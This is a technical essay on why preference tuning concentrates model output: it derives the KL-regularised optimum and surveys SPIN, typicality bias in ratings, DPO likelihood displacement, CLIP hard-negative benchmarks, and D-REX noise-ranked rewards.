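KL-regularised training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof of the formula for the trained model π₁. For a single prompt, the reward r(y) equals β log exp( r(y)/β ), so both terms fit into one logarithm:

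−β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ) ) ]

Dividing π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) by Z, its total over all outputs, gives a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. An actual training run may not reach it.

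With r = log p, the factor exp( r/β ) becomes p^(1/β), so π* is proportional to π₀ · p^(1/β). Suppose the developer has first fine-tuned the model on the reference outputs, so that π₀ is close to p. Then

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Sharpening a distribution means raising its probabilities to a power above one and renormalising. In the example with four equally good answers, A, B, C and D make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the references. At β = 1 the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing them by their total gives 68.5%, 24.7%, 6.2% and 0.7%. At β = 0.1 the power is 11, and A makes up 99.6% of the output.

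*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability as long as the starting model does, and concludes that the KL term prevents mode collapse. That conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.1, D keeps a probability of about one in a hundred billion, so in practice no user would see it.

The starting model matters less as β shrinks. Suppose π₀ reverses the shares, giving D 50% of the time and A 5%. At β = 1, the effects of the starting model and the reward partly cancel, and the optimum gives B and C 32% each and A and D 18% each. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A, the most common answer among the references, 98% of the time, even though the starting model rarely gave it.

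Concentrating output on the most common answer does no harm if that answer is right and the task needs only one. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the log-likelihood of a model's whole response as the reward, with no preference labels. They drew 50 responses per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across the reasoning tasks and models they tried, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, correct responses from one small model were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Choosing a villain's name has no correct answer, so concentration would only remove choices.

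### Negatives from the model's own output

If the negatives are independent samples from the starting model, the ideal reward is log( p/π₀ ). The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ( p(y) / π₀(y) )^(1/β)

At β = 1, π₀ cancels and the result is p, with no sharpening. If π₀ equals p, every output gets the same reward, so optimisation leaves the model unchanged at any β.

A smaller β overshoots. The weaker model from the earlier example gives the four answers 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the time. D is 2.5 times as common among the references as in this model's output, the largest ratio of the four. A small β magnifies that ratio until D dominates the output.

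| Starting model | Source of negatives | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as references | Random swap | 10 | 52.2% | 29.8% | 13.9% | 4.1% |
| Same as references | Random swap | 1 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Same as references | Random swap | 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Weaker model | Its own samples | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Weaker model | Its own samples | 0.5 | 37.1% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
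| Weaker model | Its own samples | 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 81.5% |

A small β therefore concentrates output on the answers the reference writers gave most often if the negatives are made by symmetric damage, and on the answers the model most underproduced if the negatives are its own samples.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a practical example of the second case. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) take prompts from a fine-tuning dataset and use the dataset's responses as chosen outputs and the current model's responses, which are natural negatives, as rejected ones. They train with a loss of the same form as DPO's, then use the improved model to generate the next round's negatives. They prove that, with the logistic loss, solving a round exactly gives the formula above, with the current model in place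 of π₀. They also prove that a model equal to p is already at the minimum.

The formula also implies that repeated exact rounds converge to p only when β is above 0.5. Each round multiplies the log ratio between the model and p by 1 − 1/β, apart from a constant. At β = 2 this gap halves every round. At β = 0.5 it changes sign without shrinking, so the weaker model's share of A goes from 60% to 37% and back to 60%. Below 0.5 the gap grows. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger coefficient as the model nears the target, for stability.

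Chen and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues, and sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added less. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogues added less than one point. The shrinking gains are consistent with a process that stops at p, but also with diminishing returns. The benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics, so they don't measure whether the model reproduced the reference distribution's variety. OpenAI's models had produced the dialogues, so p was itself chatbot text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits what the method can achieve.

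Corrupted negatives could in principle also give an ideal reward of log( p/π₀ ), if the starting model fills blanked-out words in a way consistent with π₀. There would then be no sharpening at β = 1.

### A preference for the typical in human ratings

Typicality can also enter a reward through human ratings, with no corruption involved. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar and predictable text, partly because text that is easy to process seems truer and better. They model the reward as

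r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

plus noise that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels. Here r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the weight of typicality under the starting model. Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β )

Among equally useful responses, the second factor is constant, so any positive α sharpens the starting model. The result for symmetric damage is the special case in which α = 1, usefulness has no effect, and π₀ equals p.

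Suppose the starting model gives A ten times as often as D. For D to become as probable as A after training, the formula requires its usefulness to exceed A's by (α + β) · ln 10, or about 2.3 times the sum of the two coefficients. At β = 0.1, the required lead is 0.23 if the reward is unbiased (α = 0) and 2.5 if α = 1. Lowering β further can't bring the lead below 2.3 when α = 1. A small β therefore helps a rare, excellent answer if the reward is unbiased, but it doesn't remove a bias in the reward.

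To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They used logistic regression to predict which response was rated more helpful, based on the difference in average log-likelihood per token. With likelihoods from two base models, they estimated α at 0.57 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the difference from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raised the predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

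These numbers can't go directly into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give a power of 6.7. If the reward instead contains the average, the power for responses that are all T tokens long is 1 + α/(βT), which is 1.03 for responses of 200 tokens and 1.29 for a joke of 20 tokens. No single power applies when responses differ in length. A clearly measurable preference among raters can therefore imply much weaker sharpening than the original formula suggests, at least for long responses.

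Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. The clearer or better organised one may be both more helpful and more predictable, in which case part of α measures quality. The reported regressions also have no term for length, which can affect both helpfulness ratings and average likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues then checked four more preference datasets with five base models. The models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in about 54% to 62% of pairs. This check didn't hold quality constant, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so human psychology can't directly explain the choices in it. All of this is ordinary preference data, so the estimates don't measure the strength of any bias that corrupted negatives create.

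If preference tuning passes raters' taste on to models, tuned models might favour predictable text when they act as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage of training write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable to an outside model, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr. Almost all of that change came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any preference pairs.

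When the tuned judges were asked which of two stories was better, the estimated increase in their preference for the more predictable one was below one percentage point for every judge, though it could be as large as about five points on the pairs that differed most. The study used only ten story prompts, and its judges were models asked for a verdict, not reward models. The result doesn't contradict the bias in human ratings, but it weakens the idea that models learn that bias as a general preference.

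### Collapse under a perfect reward

Others attribute the problem to the training objective. Xiao and colleagues assume a reward that captures human preferences exactly, so that the gap in reward between two responses corresponds to the proportion of people who prefer one to the other. If 51% of people prefer the first response, a model trained to maximise reward with no KL term produces it every time. A KL term prevents that, but it carries over the starting model's biases. At β = 1, the odds between two responses after training are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward implies.

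Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the starting model recommends apples 90% of the time. After training with β = 1, it recommends them 95.5% of the time. It would end up at 70% only if it had started evenly split. At β = 0.1, even a model that started evenly split would recommend apples more than 99.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority view practically disappears, preference collapse.

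Their evidence for how common this is needs careful interpretation, because a model can find one response far more probable than another and still produce very varied output. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response. They suspect differences in length cause this, since a response's probability tends to fall exponentially with its length. Over a long response, small differences in probability per token multiply into a huge ratio, but both responses may still be so improbable that neither ever appears twice.

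The proposed remedy replaces the KL term with a reward for varied output, measured by entropy, the average of −log π(y). The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)). If the reward is log p, the optimum is p, so the sharpening from symmetric damage would disappear. The plain version made the larger model answer one prompt by repeating the word "thank", because the reward model was unreliable on meaningless text. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses with reasonably high probability under the starting model. In experiments on human comparisons, this reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

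Whether an answer's share of outputs should match its share of rater preferences is a separate question. A restaurant chain polling for a new menu item would want the shares to match, but a user who asks which gas makes bread rise would not want the wrong answer 30% of the time because 30% of raters chose it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio between two outputs at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

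π*(u) / π*(v) = ( π₀(u) / π₀(v) ) · exp( ( r(u) − r(v) ) / β )

As β falls, a given difference in reward has an exponentially larger effect on the odds between two answers. At β = 0.001, a value given as an example of low regularisation, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two answers earn the same reward, as when an automatic checker gives every correct solution one point, the odds between them stay the same as in the starting model at every β. Training then removes wrong answers but leaves rare correct answers just as rare relative to common correct ones.

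GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good outputs equally probable. If the starting model gives A ten times as often as D, D needs an extra reward of 2.3β to become as probable as A. In the typicality model, this sets α to −β among the good outputs, which makes the exponent zero. They report more diverse output without a loss of quality, both in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. Their analysis and remedy do not depend on how the negatives were made.

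### Which explanations can hold together

These accounts mostly describe different factors in the same formula. The starting model sets the initial odds, raters or corrupted negatives can add a typicality term to the reward, and a small β magnifies any differences in reward. All three can operate in one training run. *Verbalized Sampling* and Xiao and colleagues both argue that collapse could occur even if another part of the process were perfect, and their arguments are compatible because each assumes a different part is perfect.

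They do make different predictions about answers that are equally good. If the reward scores these answers equally, the optimum keeps the starting model's proportions among them, so an exact optimum can't make them less varied. If their variety does fall, either the reward scores them differently or the run has departed from the optimum. Different scores could come from a typicality bias or from random error in the reward model. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in one answer's favour multiplies its odds by 148. Random error would favour a rare answer about as often as a common one, so counting which answers gain would help to distinguish it from a typicality bias.

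### Where real training departs from the optimum

Few training runs reach the optimum, π*. In an idealised form of reward training with no KL term, each step multiplies every output's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then renormalises. After n steps the model's output distribution is proportional to π₀ · exp(nηr), which is the optimum for training with a KL term and β = 1/(nη). Training for longer therefore has the same effect as lowering β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL term as only opposing that pressure.

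With a KL term, the same idealised process moves the log-probabilities in a straight line from the starting model to π*. In the example with random swaps and β = 0.1, stopping halfway gives a power of 6 instead of 11, and A's share is 95.5% instead of 99.6%. This illustrates Xiao and colleagues' point that early stopping reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

In theory, DPO has the same optimum if the pairs connect all the outputs and each output can win against the others. This condition fails when damaged outputs always lose. The loss then has no minimum, so no value of β sets a stopping point.

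DPO can make the chosen output less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, so training can lower both, as long as it lowers the rejected one more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability moves to outputs outside the pair. They trained small language models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 during training, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

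This happens because a network's outputs share parameters. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's, while the probability of a word aligned with the difference between them can rise. In a larger test, Razin and colleagues used ordinary preference pairs, not deliberately corrupted ones, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop.

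A related effect moves probability towards the answers the model already favours. Ren and Sutherland (2025) call it the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on other models' outputs makes even desired responses less likely. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits. A training step that lowers one output's probability raises every other output's logit in proportion to that output's current probability. In the four-answer example, one large step that penalises only D lowers it from 5% to 1.4% and raises A from 50% to 58%, but B and C also fall, to 28% and 12%. This concentration comes from the way the update works, since the reward contains no preference for A.

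Squeezing is strongest when the rejected output was already improbable, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images, similarly links the effect to "easy negatives". The DPO loss reduces the weight of pairs that the model already gets right, but often not enough to prevent squeezing. Crude corruptions, such as a garbled word in a fluent sentence, are improbable and easy to reject, so they seem likely to cause squeezing. SPIN's negatives should cause less of it because the model has just produced them.

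How strongly either effect applies to near-identical copies is uncertain. In the bread example, the push on the rejected word's rivals cancels at the swapped word because both words follow the same text. Shared parameters can still lower the probability of "carbon dioxide" along with that of "oxygen". After the swap, training raises the probability of "which the gluten traps as bubbles" in one context and lowers it in the other. These updates nearly cancel if the network represents the two contexts almost identically. The vocabulary-overlap filter in *SALUTE* would exclude many near-identical pairs, which may prevent some displacement.

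## Do trained models learn to detect alteration instead of judging content?

When training always marks the damaged copy as worse, only experiments can show which difference between originals and copies a model has learned from. The best-controlled experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and test models that match pictures to captions. Captions are useful here because anyone can check an altered caption against the picture to see if it is still true.

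### Matching captions to pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, and the similarity of the two lists is the matching score. This score corresponds to a reward r(x, y), where the picture is the prompt x and the caption is the output y. During CLIP's original training, the negatives were captions of other pictures, so the model rarely had to distinguish two captions with almost the same words.

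Researchers tested that ability by giving the model a picture, its human caption and an altered copy of the caption. A replace edit changes one word or phrase, turning "cutting board next to pan" into "cutting board far from pan". A swap edit exchanges two parts, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". These altered captions, which the literature calls hard negatives, are corrupted negatives whose reference output is the human caption. CLIP did badly on these tests. Several groups then fine-tuned it on similar altered captions, and its scores rose sharply.

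### Scorers that never see the picture

In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked how well a model could do on these tests without the picture. They used a grammar checker and Vera, a language model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and had each choose the caption it scored higher. On 9 of 10 tasks from three benchmarks, at least one of the two beat all 17 CLIP models they tried. When the edit swapped attributes between two objects, as with the cat and the door, Vera chose correctly 82.6% of the time and the best CLIP model 63.4%. The exception was a task with replaced objects, where the best CLIP model scored 87.9% and Vera 82.5%.

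The cause was how the benchmarks made their negatives. People wrote the original captions about real photographs, so the originals nearly always make sense. The rules for editing them didn't account for meaning and produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Sheep is hardwood". The originals were therefore more typical of text at large than the edited copies. This proves that a model could do well on the tests by choosing the more typical caption, but not that the fine-tuned models did so.

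To find out, Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe, a benchmark without the shortcut. They had ChatGPT write the altered captions and told it to keep them fluent and sensible. People then removed false negatives, such as a caption that changed "child" to "girl" when the child in the picture was a girl.

The last step, adversarial refinement, removed what remained of the two known cues. For every pair, Hsieh and colleagues subtracted the copy's plausibility score from the original's, and did the same for grammar. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each pair is a point in a square. They divided the square into 100 by 100 cells and matched each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. If one cell held more pairs than its opposite, they randomly removed pairs from it until the two held the same number. Suppose the original leads by about 0.3 on plausibility and 0.1 on grammar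 in 40 pairs, and the copy leads by those margins in 25. The procedure keeps 25 of each, so those margins no longer reveal which caption is the original. The refinement left 7,512 pairs, on which both blind scorers did no better than chance.

Hsieh and colleagues then compared CLIP models fine-tuned on the same captions with and without altered copies. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

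| Edits in training and test | Rule-made test, without copies | Rule-made test, with copies | SugarCrepe, without copies | SugarCrepe, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Swap | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |

The gain from training on altered copies shrank from 17.5 points on the rule-made tests to 3.5 on SugarCrepe for replacements, and from 25.7 to 5.4 for swaps. Little of this difference is explained by the plain models starting higher on SugarCrepe and having less room to improve, since training on copies removed about 80% of the remaining errors on the rule-made tests and about 20% on SugarCrepe. In the extreme case, negation, training on copies with "no" or "not" inserted raised accuracy on such copies from 61.2% to 99.5%, because the model only had to notice the inserted word.

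Most of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared after the repair. Some of the loss may be an ordinary failure to generalise, since ChatGPT's edits differ from the rule-made edits used in training. The small gains that remained don't prove better judgment either, because SugarCrepe still contains cues that a model can use without seeing the picture. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict the words of web captions and had it choose the caption with the higher average log-probability per token. Without seeing the pictures, the model scored 78.8% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model. It scored 82.3% after further training on captions from COCO, the collection that supplied SugarCrepe's original captions.

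The further training made the blind model a better measure of typicality under the reference distribution and raised its accuracy on replaced objects from 58% to 71%. Balancing the data against one scorer also does little to protect it from others. In Udandarao and colleagues' test, the grammar checker used in the refinement averaged 52.7%, but two closely related models scored about 68% and a larger language model scored 79.5%.

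### Brown, blue and chestnut grass

A more direct test is to alter a caption without making it false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) call such a copy a hard positive in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. They report image-caption matching scores for a picture of brown grass from untuned CLIP, a model fine-tuned on false copies, and their own model, which they trained on both false and true copies.

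| Caption | Untuned CLIP | Trained on false copies | Trained on false and true copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Untuned CLIP scores the false caption, "blue grass", above the original. Training on false copies corrects that error but introduces another, because the true edit, "chestnut grass", now scores below the false one. The true edit lowers the caption's score by 0.018 points, twice as much as the false edit does. A benchmark with only the original and the false copy would show an improvement.

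Kamath and colleagues wrote hard positives, which are altered captions that remain true, for 56,191 pictures from existing benchmarks. Together with the benchmarks' hard negatives, which are altered captions that are false, this makes 112,382 altered captions. About half of the hard positives replace a word with a synonym, such as "white" with "ivory". The rest change the word order but keep each attribute with its object, as in "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes an item only if it scores both the original caption and the hard positive above the hard negative. People got about 99% right on a sample of 200 items.

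Adding the hard positive lowered untuned CLIP's accuracy by 12.9 points on average. Seven models that other groups had fine-tuned on false copies lost between 10.9 and 38.7 points, depending on the model and the type of edit. The raw losses overstate the damage, because adding the hard positive also lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 33.3%. Comparing each model with untuned CLIP is fairer. DAC-LLM, the model that lost the most, led CLIP by 26 points on replacements without hard positives and by 2 points with them.

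### Typical wording or traces of editing?

Kamath and colleagues explain the result as "perturbation detection". Every altered caption the models saw in training was wrong, so a model could succeed by learning to recognise alteration. A preference for typical wording would explain the grass example equally well. The difference matters for preference tuning because reward models mostly score unedited outputs. A model that only detected editing would hardly distinguish between them, while one that preferred typical wording would favour the commonplace ones.

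CLIP scores each caption without comparing it to the original, so it can recognise an edit only from traces in the wording, such as an odd combination of words. Wording with such traces is usually improbable too, which makes it hard to tell whether CLIP is detecting edits or preferring typical captions. The synonyms don't help to separate these explanations, because nearly four in five of the replaced attributes are common colour names changed to rarer ones such as "ebony" and "sapphire". Reordered captions do help, because they are edited but about as typical as the originals.

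Kamath and colleagues do not report how often the hard positive beats the false caption, but it can be calculated from their other figures. They give the share of items in which the original caption beats the false one (a), the share in which both true captions do (b), and the share in which exactly one does, which they call brittleness (k). Only the original wins in a − b of the items, so only the hard positive wins in k − (a − b). Adding b, the share in which both win, gives the hard positive's total, 2b + k − a. The table lists the results as percentages.

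| Model | False copies in training | Replace: original wins | Replace: synonym wins | Swap: original wins | Swap: reordered caption wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | none | 61.6 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| NegCLIP | swaps | 68.6 | 57.1 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| CREPE-Swap | swaps | 63.5 | 57.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| CREPE-Replace | replacements | 73.7 | 58.0 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
| SVLC | replacements | 76.6 | 52.3 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
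| SVLC+Pos | replacements | 64.3 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| DAC-LLM | replacements | 87.6 | 50.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| DAC-SAM | replacements | 86.9 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 69.1 |

The models chose reordered captions over false ones almost as often as they chose the originals, with a gap of at most two points, so they did not score captions lower merely for having been edited. They chose captions with synonyms far less often. DAC-LLM chose the original over the false caption 87.6% of the time, but when a synonym replaced the original word, it did no better than chance. These results fit a preference for wording typical of the reference captions better than they fit a general ability to detect editing.

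The swap results don't establish that the models learned to use the picture. Vera, which takes no image input, scored 82.6% on swapped captions from the same source. A model that had learned only that cats crouch and doors open would rank both true captions above "the open cat and the crouched door". Only captions that are true but implausible, such as one for a photograph of grass painted blue, would show whether the picture affects a model's ranking more than typical wording does.

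The synonym results may have other causes. If a script draws false colours evenly from a long list, "chestnut" will appear more often in damaged captions than in originals, which alone would lower its score under a reward of the form log(p/q). "Chestnut" also names a narrower range of colours than "brown", so a slightly lower score may be justified. Some of the preference also existed before fine-tuning. On attributes alone, untuned CLIP ranked the original above the false caption 68% of the time, but ranked the synonym above the false caption only 55% of the time.

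Kamath and colleagues also argue that the oversensitivity transfers from one type of edit to another, which would support the idea that models learn to detect alteration in general. The evidence for transfer is weak. The five models trained on replacements averaged 23.2% brittleness on swaps, against 21.7% for untuned CLIP, but two of the five were below CLIP. The two models trained on swaps averaged 20.7% on replacements, below CLIP's 23.2%.

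### Training on harmless edits

The problem comes from training in which every edit is harmful, so the obvious remedy is to add harmless edits. Kamath and colleagues had a Llama 2 model rewrite 591,753 captions without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the originals, false copies and these rewrites, 1,775,259 captions in all, with a separate loss term for the rewrites.

Adding true copies to the training raised the share of synonyms that beat the false caption from 58.5% to 63.9% and lowered the share of originals that did so from 73.9% to 69.0%, so the gap between the two narrowed from about 15 points to 5. The gap was already small on swaps, and little changed there. Even with true copies, the model scored 58.0% on replacements under the stricter rule, while people scored 97%.

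A model trained with true copies only seems to have learned the opposite lesson, that edits never matter, and chose the original over a false replacement less often than untuned CLIP did. The benefit of adding true copies also didn't carry over between types of edit. A model that saw only swaps, true and false, ranked synonyms above false captions 57.9% of the time, barely more than CREPE-Swap, which had seen no true copies. Developers would therefore have to supply harmless examples of each kind of variation they want the score to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a related idea to reward models, using counterfactual answers written by a language model.

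Looser paraphrases gave a less clear result. SVLC+Pos differs from SVLC only in that it was also trained on paraphrases. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases made the model more oversensitive, but in their figures brittleness rose on swaps, from 20.8% to 22.8%, and fell on replacements, from 39.9% to 29.8%. Accuracy on the original captions fell on both, by 12 points on replacements and 16 on swaps.

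### Invented errors and real ones

Research on summarization offers a text-only parallel. Summarizers sometimes state things that the source article does not support. To catch these errors, researchers trained classifiers on correct summaries and damaged copies of them. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested such classifiers on errors made by real summarizers. One training set used rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns, inserted negations or added noise. The other used a paraphrasing model's tenth-best version of each summary, which they assumed was more likely to contain errors.

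The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on new examples of the damage they had trained on. Those trained on rule-made damage scored between 72% and 77% on real errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, classifiers trained on either training set scored between 51% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the errors raised the best XSum score to 78.7%.

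Two causes other than learning to spot tampering could explain much of the classifiers' failure. First, the artificial errors did not resemble the real ones. About 60% of the errors that a leading summarizer made on XSum introduced information absent from the article, whereas swapping names and pronouns often just rearranges what is there. Second, the rule-based method labels all of XSum's human-written summaries as correct, but by an earlier estimate that Goyal and Durrett cite, 75% of them contain unsupported or false content. The best classifier trained on human-marked errors in XSum did not transfer well either, scoring only 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

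Classifiers that see a summary but not its source article give more direct evidence about traces of alteration, because they can use only plausibility, grammar and similar surface features. *Falsesum* (2022) used a language model to insert errors into summaries, and such classifiers found these errors harder to detect than those in two earlier datasets, one of them made by rules. The subtler errors came with less reliable labels. In a manual check of 200 altered summaries, 14% to 19% did not contradict the source, depending on the type of error requested.

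### A reward model trained on edited captions

The CLIP and summary studies are several years old, and none trained a model with the Bradley-Terry loss. Preference tuning still creates the same incentive to use any feature that separates originals from altered copies, but the size of the effect may differ because current reward models start from much more capable language models.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. The researchers trained reward models on web captions and damaged copies of them. They left Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both text and pictures, unchanged and trained only a weighted sum of its internal values, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version. Most of the damage changed colours, numbers, sizes or positions, so "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other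 copies had shuffled sentences or an ending taken from another picture's caption, and some negatives were whole captions of other pictures.

When Li and colleagues tested the trained models on the task they had practised, every scorer ranked a real caption above a copy with a single planted error at least 93% of the time. However, when the reward model built on the eight-billion-parameter version chose from 16 undamaged captions that a model had written for the same picture, it picked one that mentioned an absent object about 40% of the time. The rate was 39% for random choice and would have been 8% for always taking the best available caption. The mismatch seen in the summaries may be part of the reason, because only about a quarter of the training pairs would regularly have introduced objects that were not in the picture.

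However, this reward model did more than detect edits or favour typical text. Given a source caption and an edited copy that was still true, the two-billion-parameter version chose the source 51% of the time, close to an even split. The larger version chose it only 29% of the time, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. The untrained model's log-likelihood, which measures how typical a text is, favoured the source 91% of the time. Training on corrupted negatives thus produced a score much less tied to typical wording than the language model's own probabilities. The kind of corruption may have helped. Changing "red" to "blue" swaps one common word for another, so rare wording would not have marked the corrupted negatives as it may have done for CLIP.

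Features that the pairs did not control for still affected the scores. About two thirds of the corrupted copies matched their originals in length, and most of the rest were shorter. The smaller reward model favoured short answers and the larger one favoured long answers, although both had trained on the same kinds of damage. On a part of one benchmark where length happened to predict the label, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger 18.7%. Such differences are to be expected when the training pairs are separable, because many different scoring rules can fit them.

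Authorship was a worse confounder. Li and colleagues also trained a version with human captions as the chosen outputs and a model's captions of the same pictures as the rejected ones. The rejected captions were natural negatives, but nobody had checked that they were worse than the human ones. This version scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and the captions it selected mentioned absent objects more often than randomly chosen captions did. It had apparently learned to tell human writing from a model's, which doesn't help when a model wrote both candidates.

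Training on natural negatives with checked labels worked better for selecting captions. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to sort a model's own answers and captions into correct and incorrect, then trained a reward model on 3,462 pairs of them. About 32% of the captions it chose mentioned objects that weren't in the image, compared with 37% of the captions the original model writes by default. Li and colleagues used the same check for absent objects to label the training captions and to measure success, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. On VL-RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two responses written by other models, this reward model scored 61.5%, below the 67.9% of the version trained on damaged captions.

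## When do degraded negatives teach real improvement?

Several experiments have trained models to prefer mediocre behaviour to worse behaviour, though none used damaged copies of text. The resulting models surpassed every output they were trained to prefer, which would be unexpected if training on degraded negatives taught only typicality.

### Ranking by the amount of noise

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses recorded demonstrations to train a program to choose whatever action the demonstrator chose in each situation, so the clone seldom does much better than the demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which deliberately worsens such a clone by adding noise. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise.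 D-REX records runs at several noise levels and labels each run as better than any run with more noise. It trains a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each run by the sum of its states' rewards. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for the behaviour that earns the most learned reward.

The noise disturbs the clone as it acts and does not alter a finished run, so the noisy runs are not strictly corrupted negatives. But they are labeled in the same way, by the amount of damage rather than by anyone's judgment of the runs.

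Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most one, and differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. Let J be the average total reward of a way of acting, measured by the true reward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ just below one. The learner wins if

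J(best possible) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where d is the largest gap in any feature's discounted total between the best possible behaviour and the learner's. The left side is the room for improvement that the demonstrator leaves. The right side is the most the learner can lose through imperfect optimisation and errors in the reward. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state can cost up to 2 units of total reward. A bad demonstrator is thus easier to beat, provided the learned reward is accurate. The theorem doesn't establish that ranking by noise produces an accurate reward.

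For that, D-REX relies on the assumption that more noise means worse performance. The supporting argument is simplified. Each state has one best action among n, and the clone finds it with a fixed probability b. The noisy clone then misses the best action with probability

(1 − b)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

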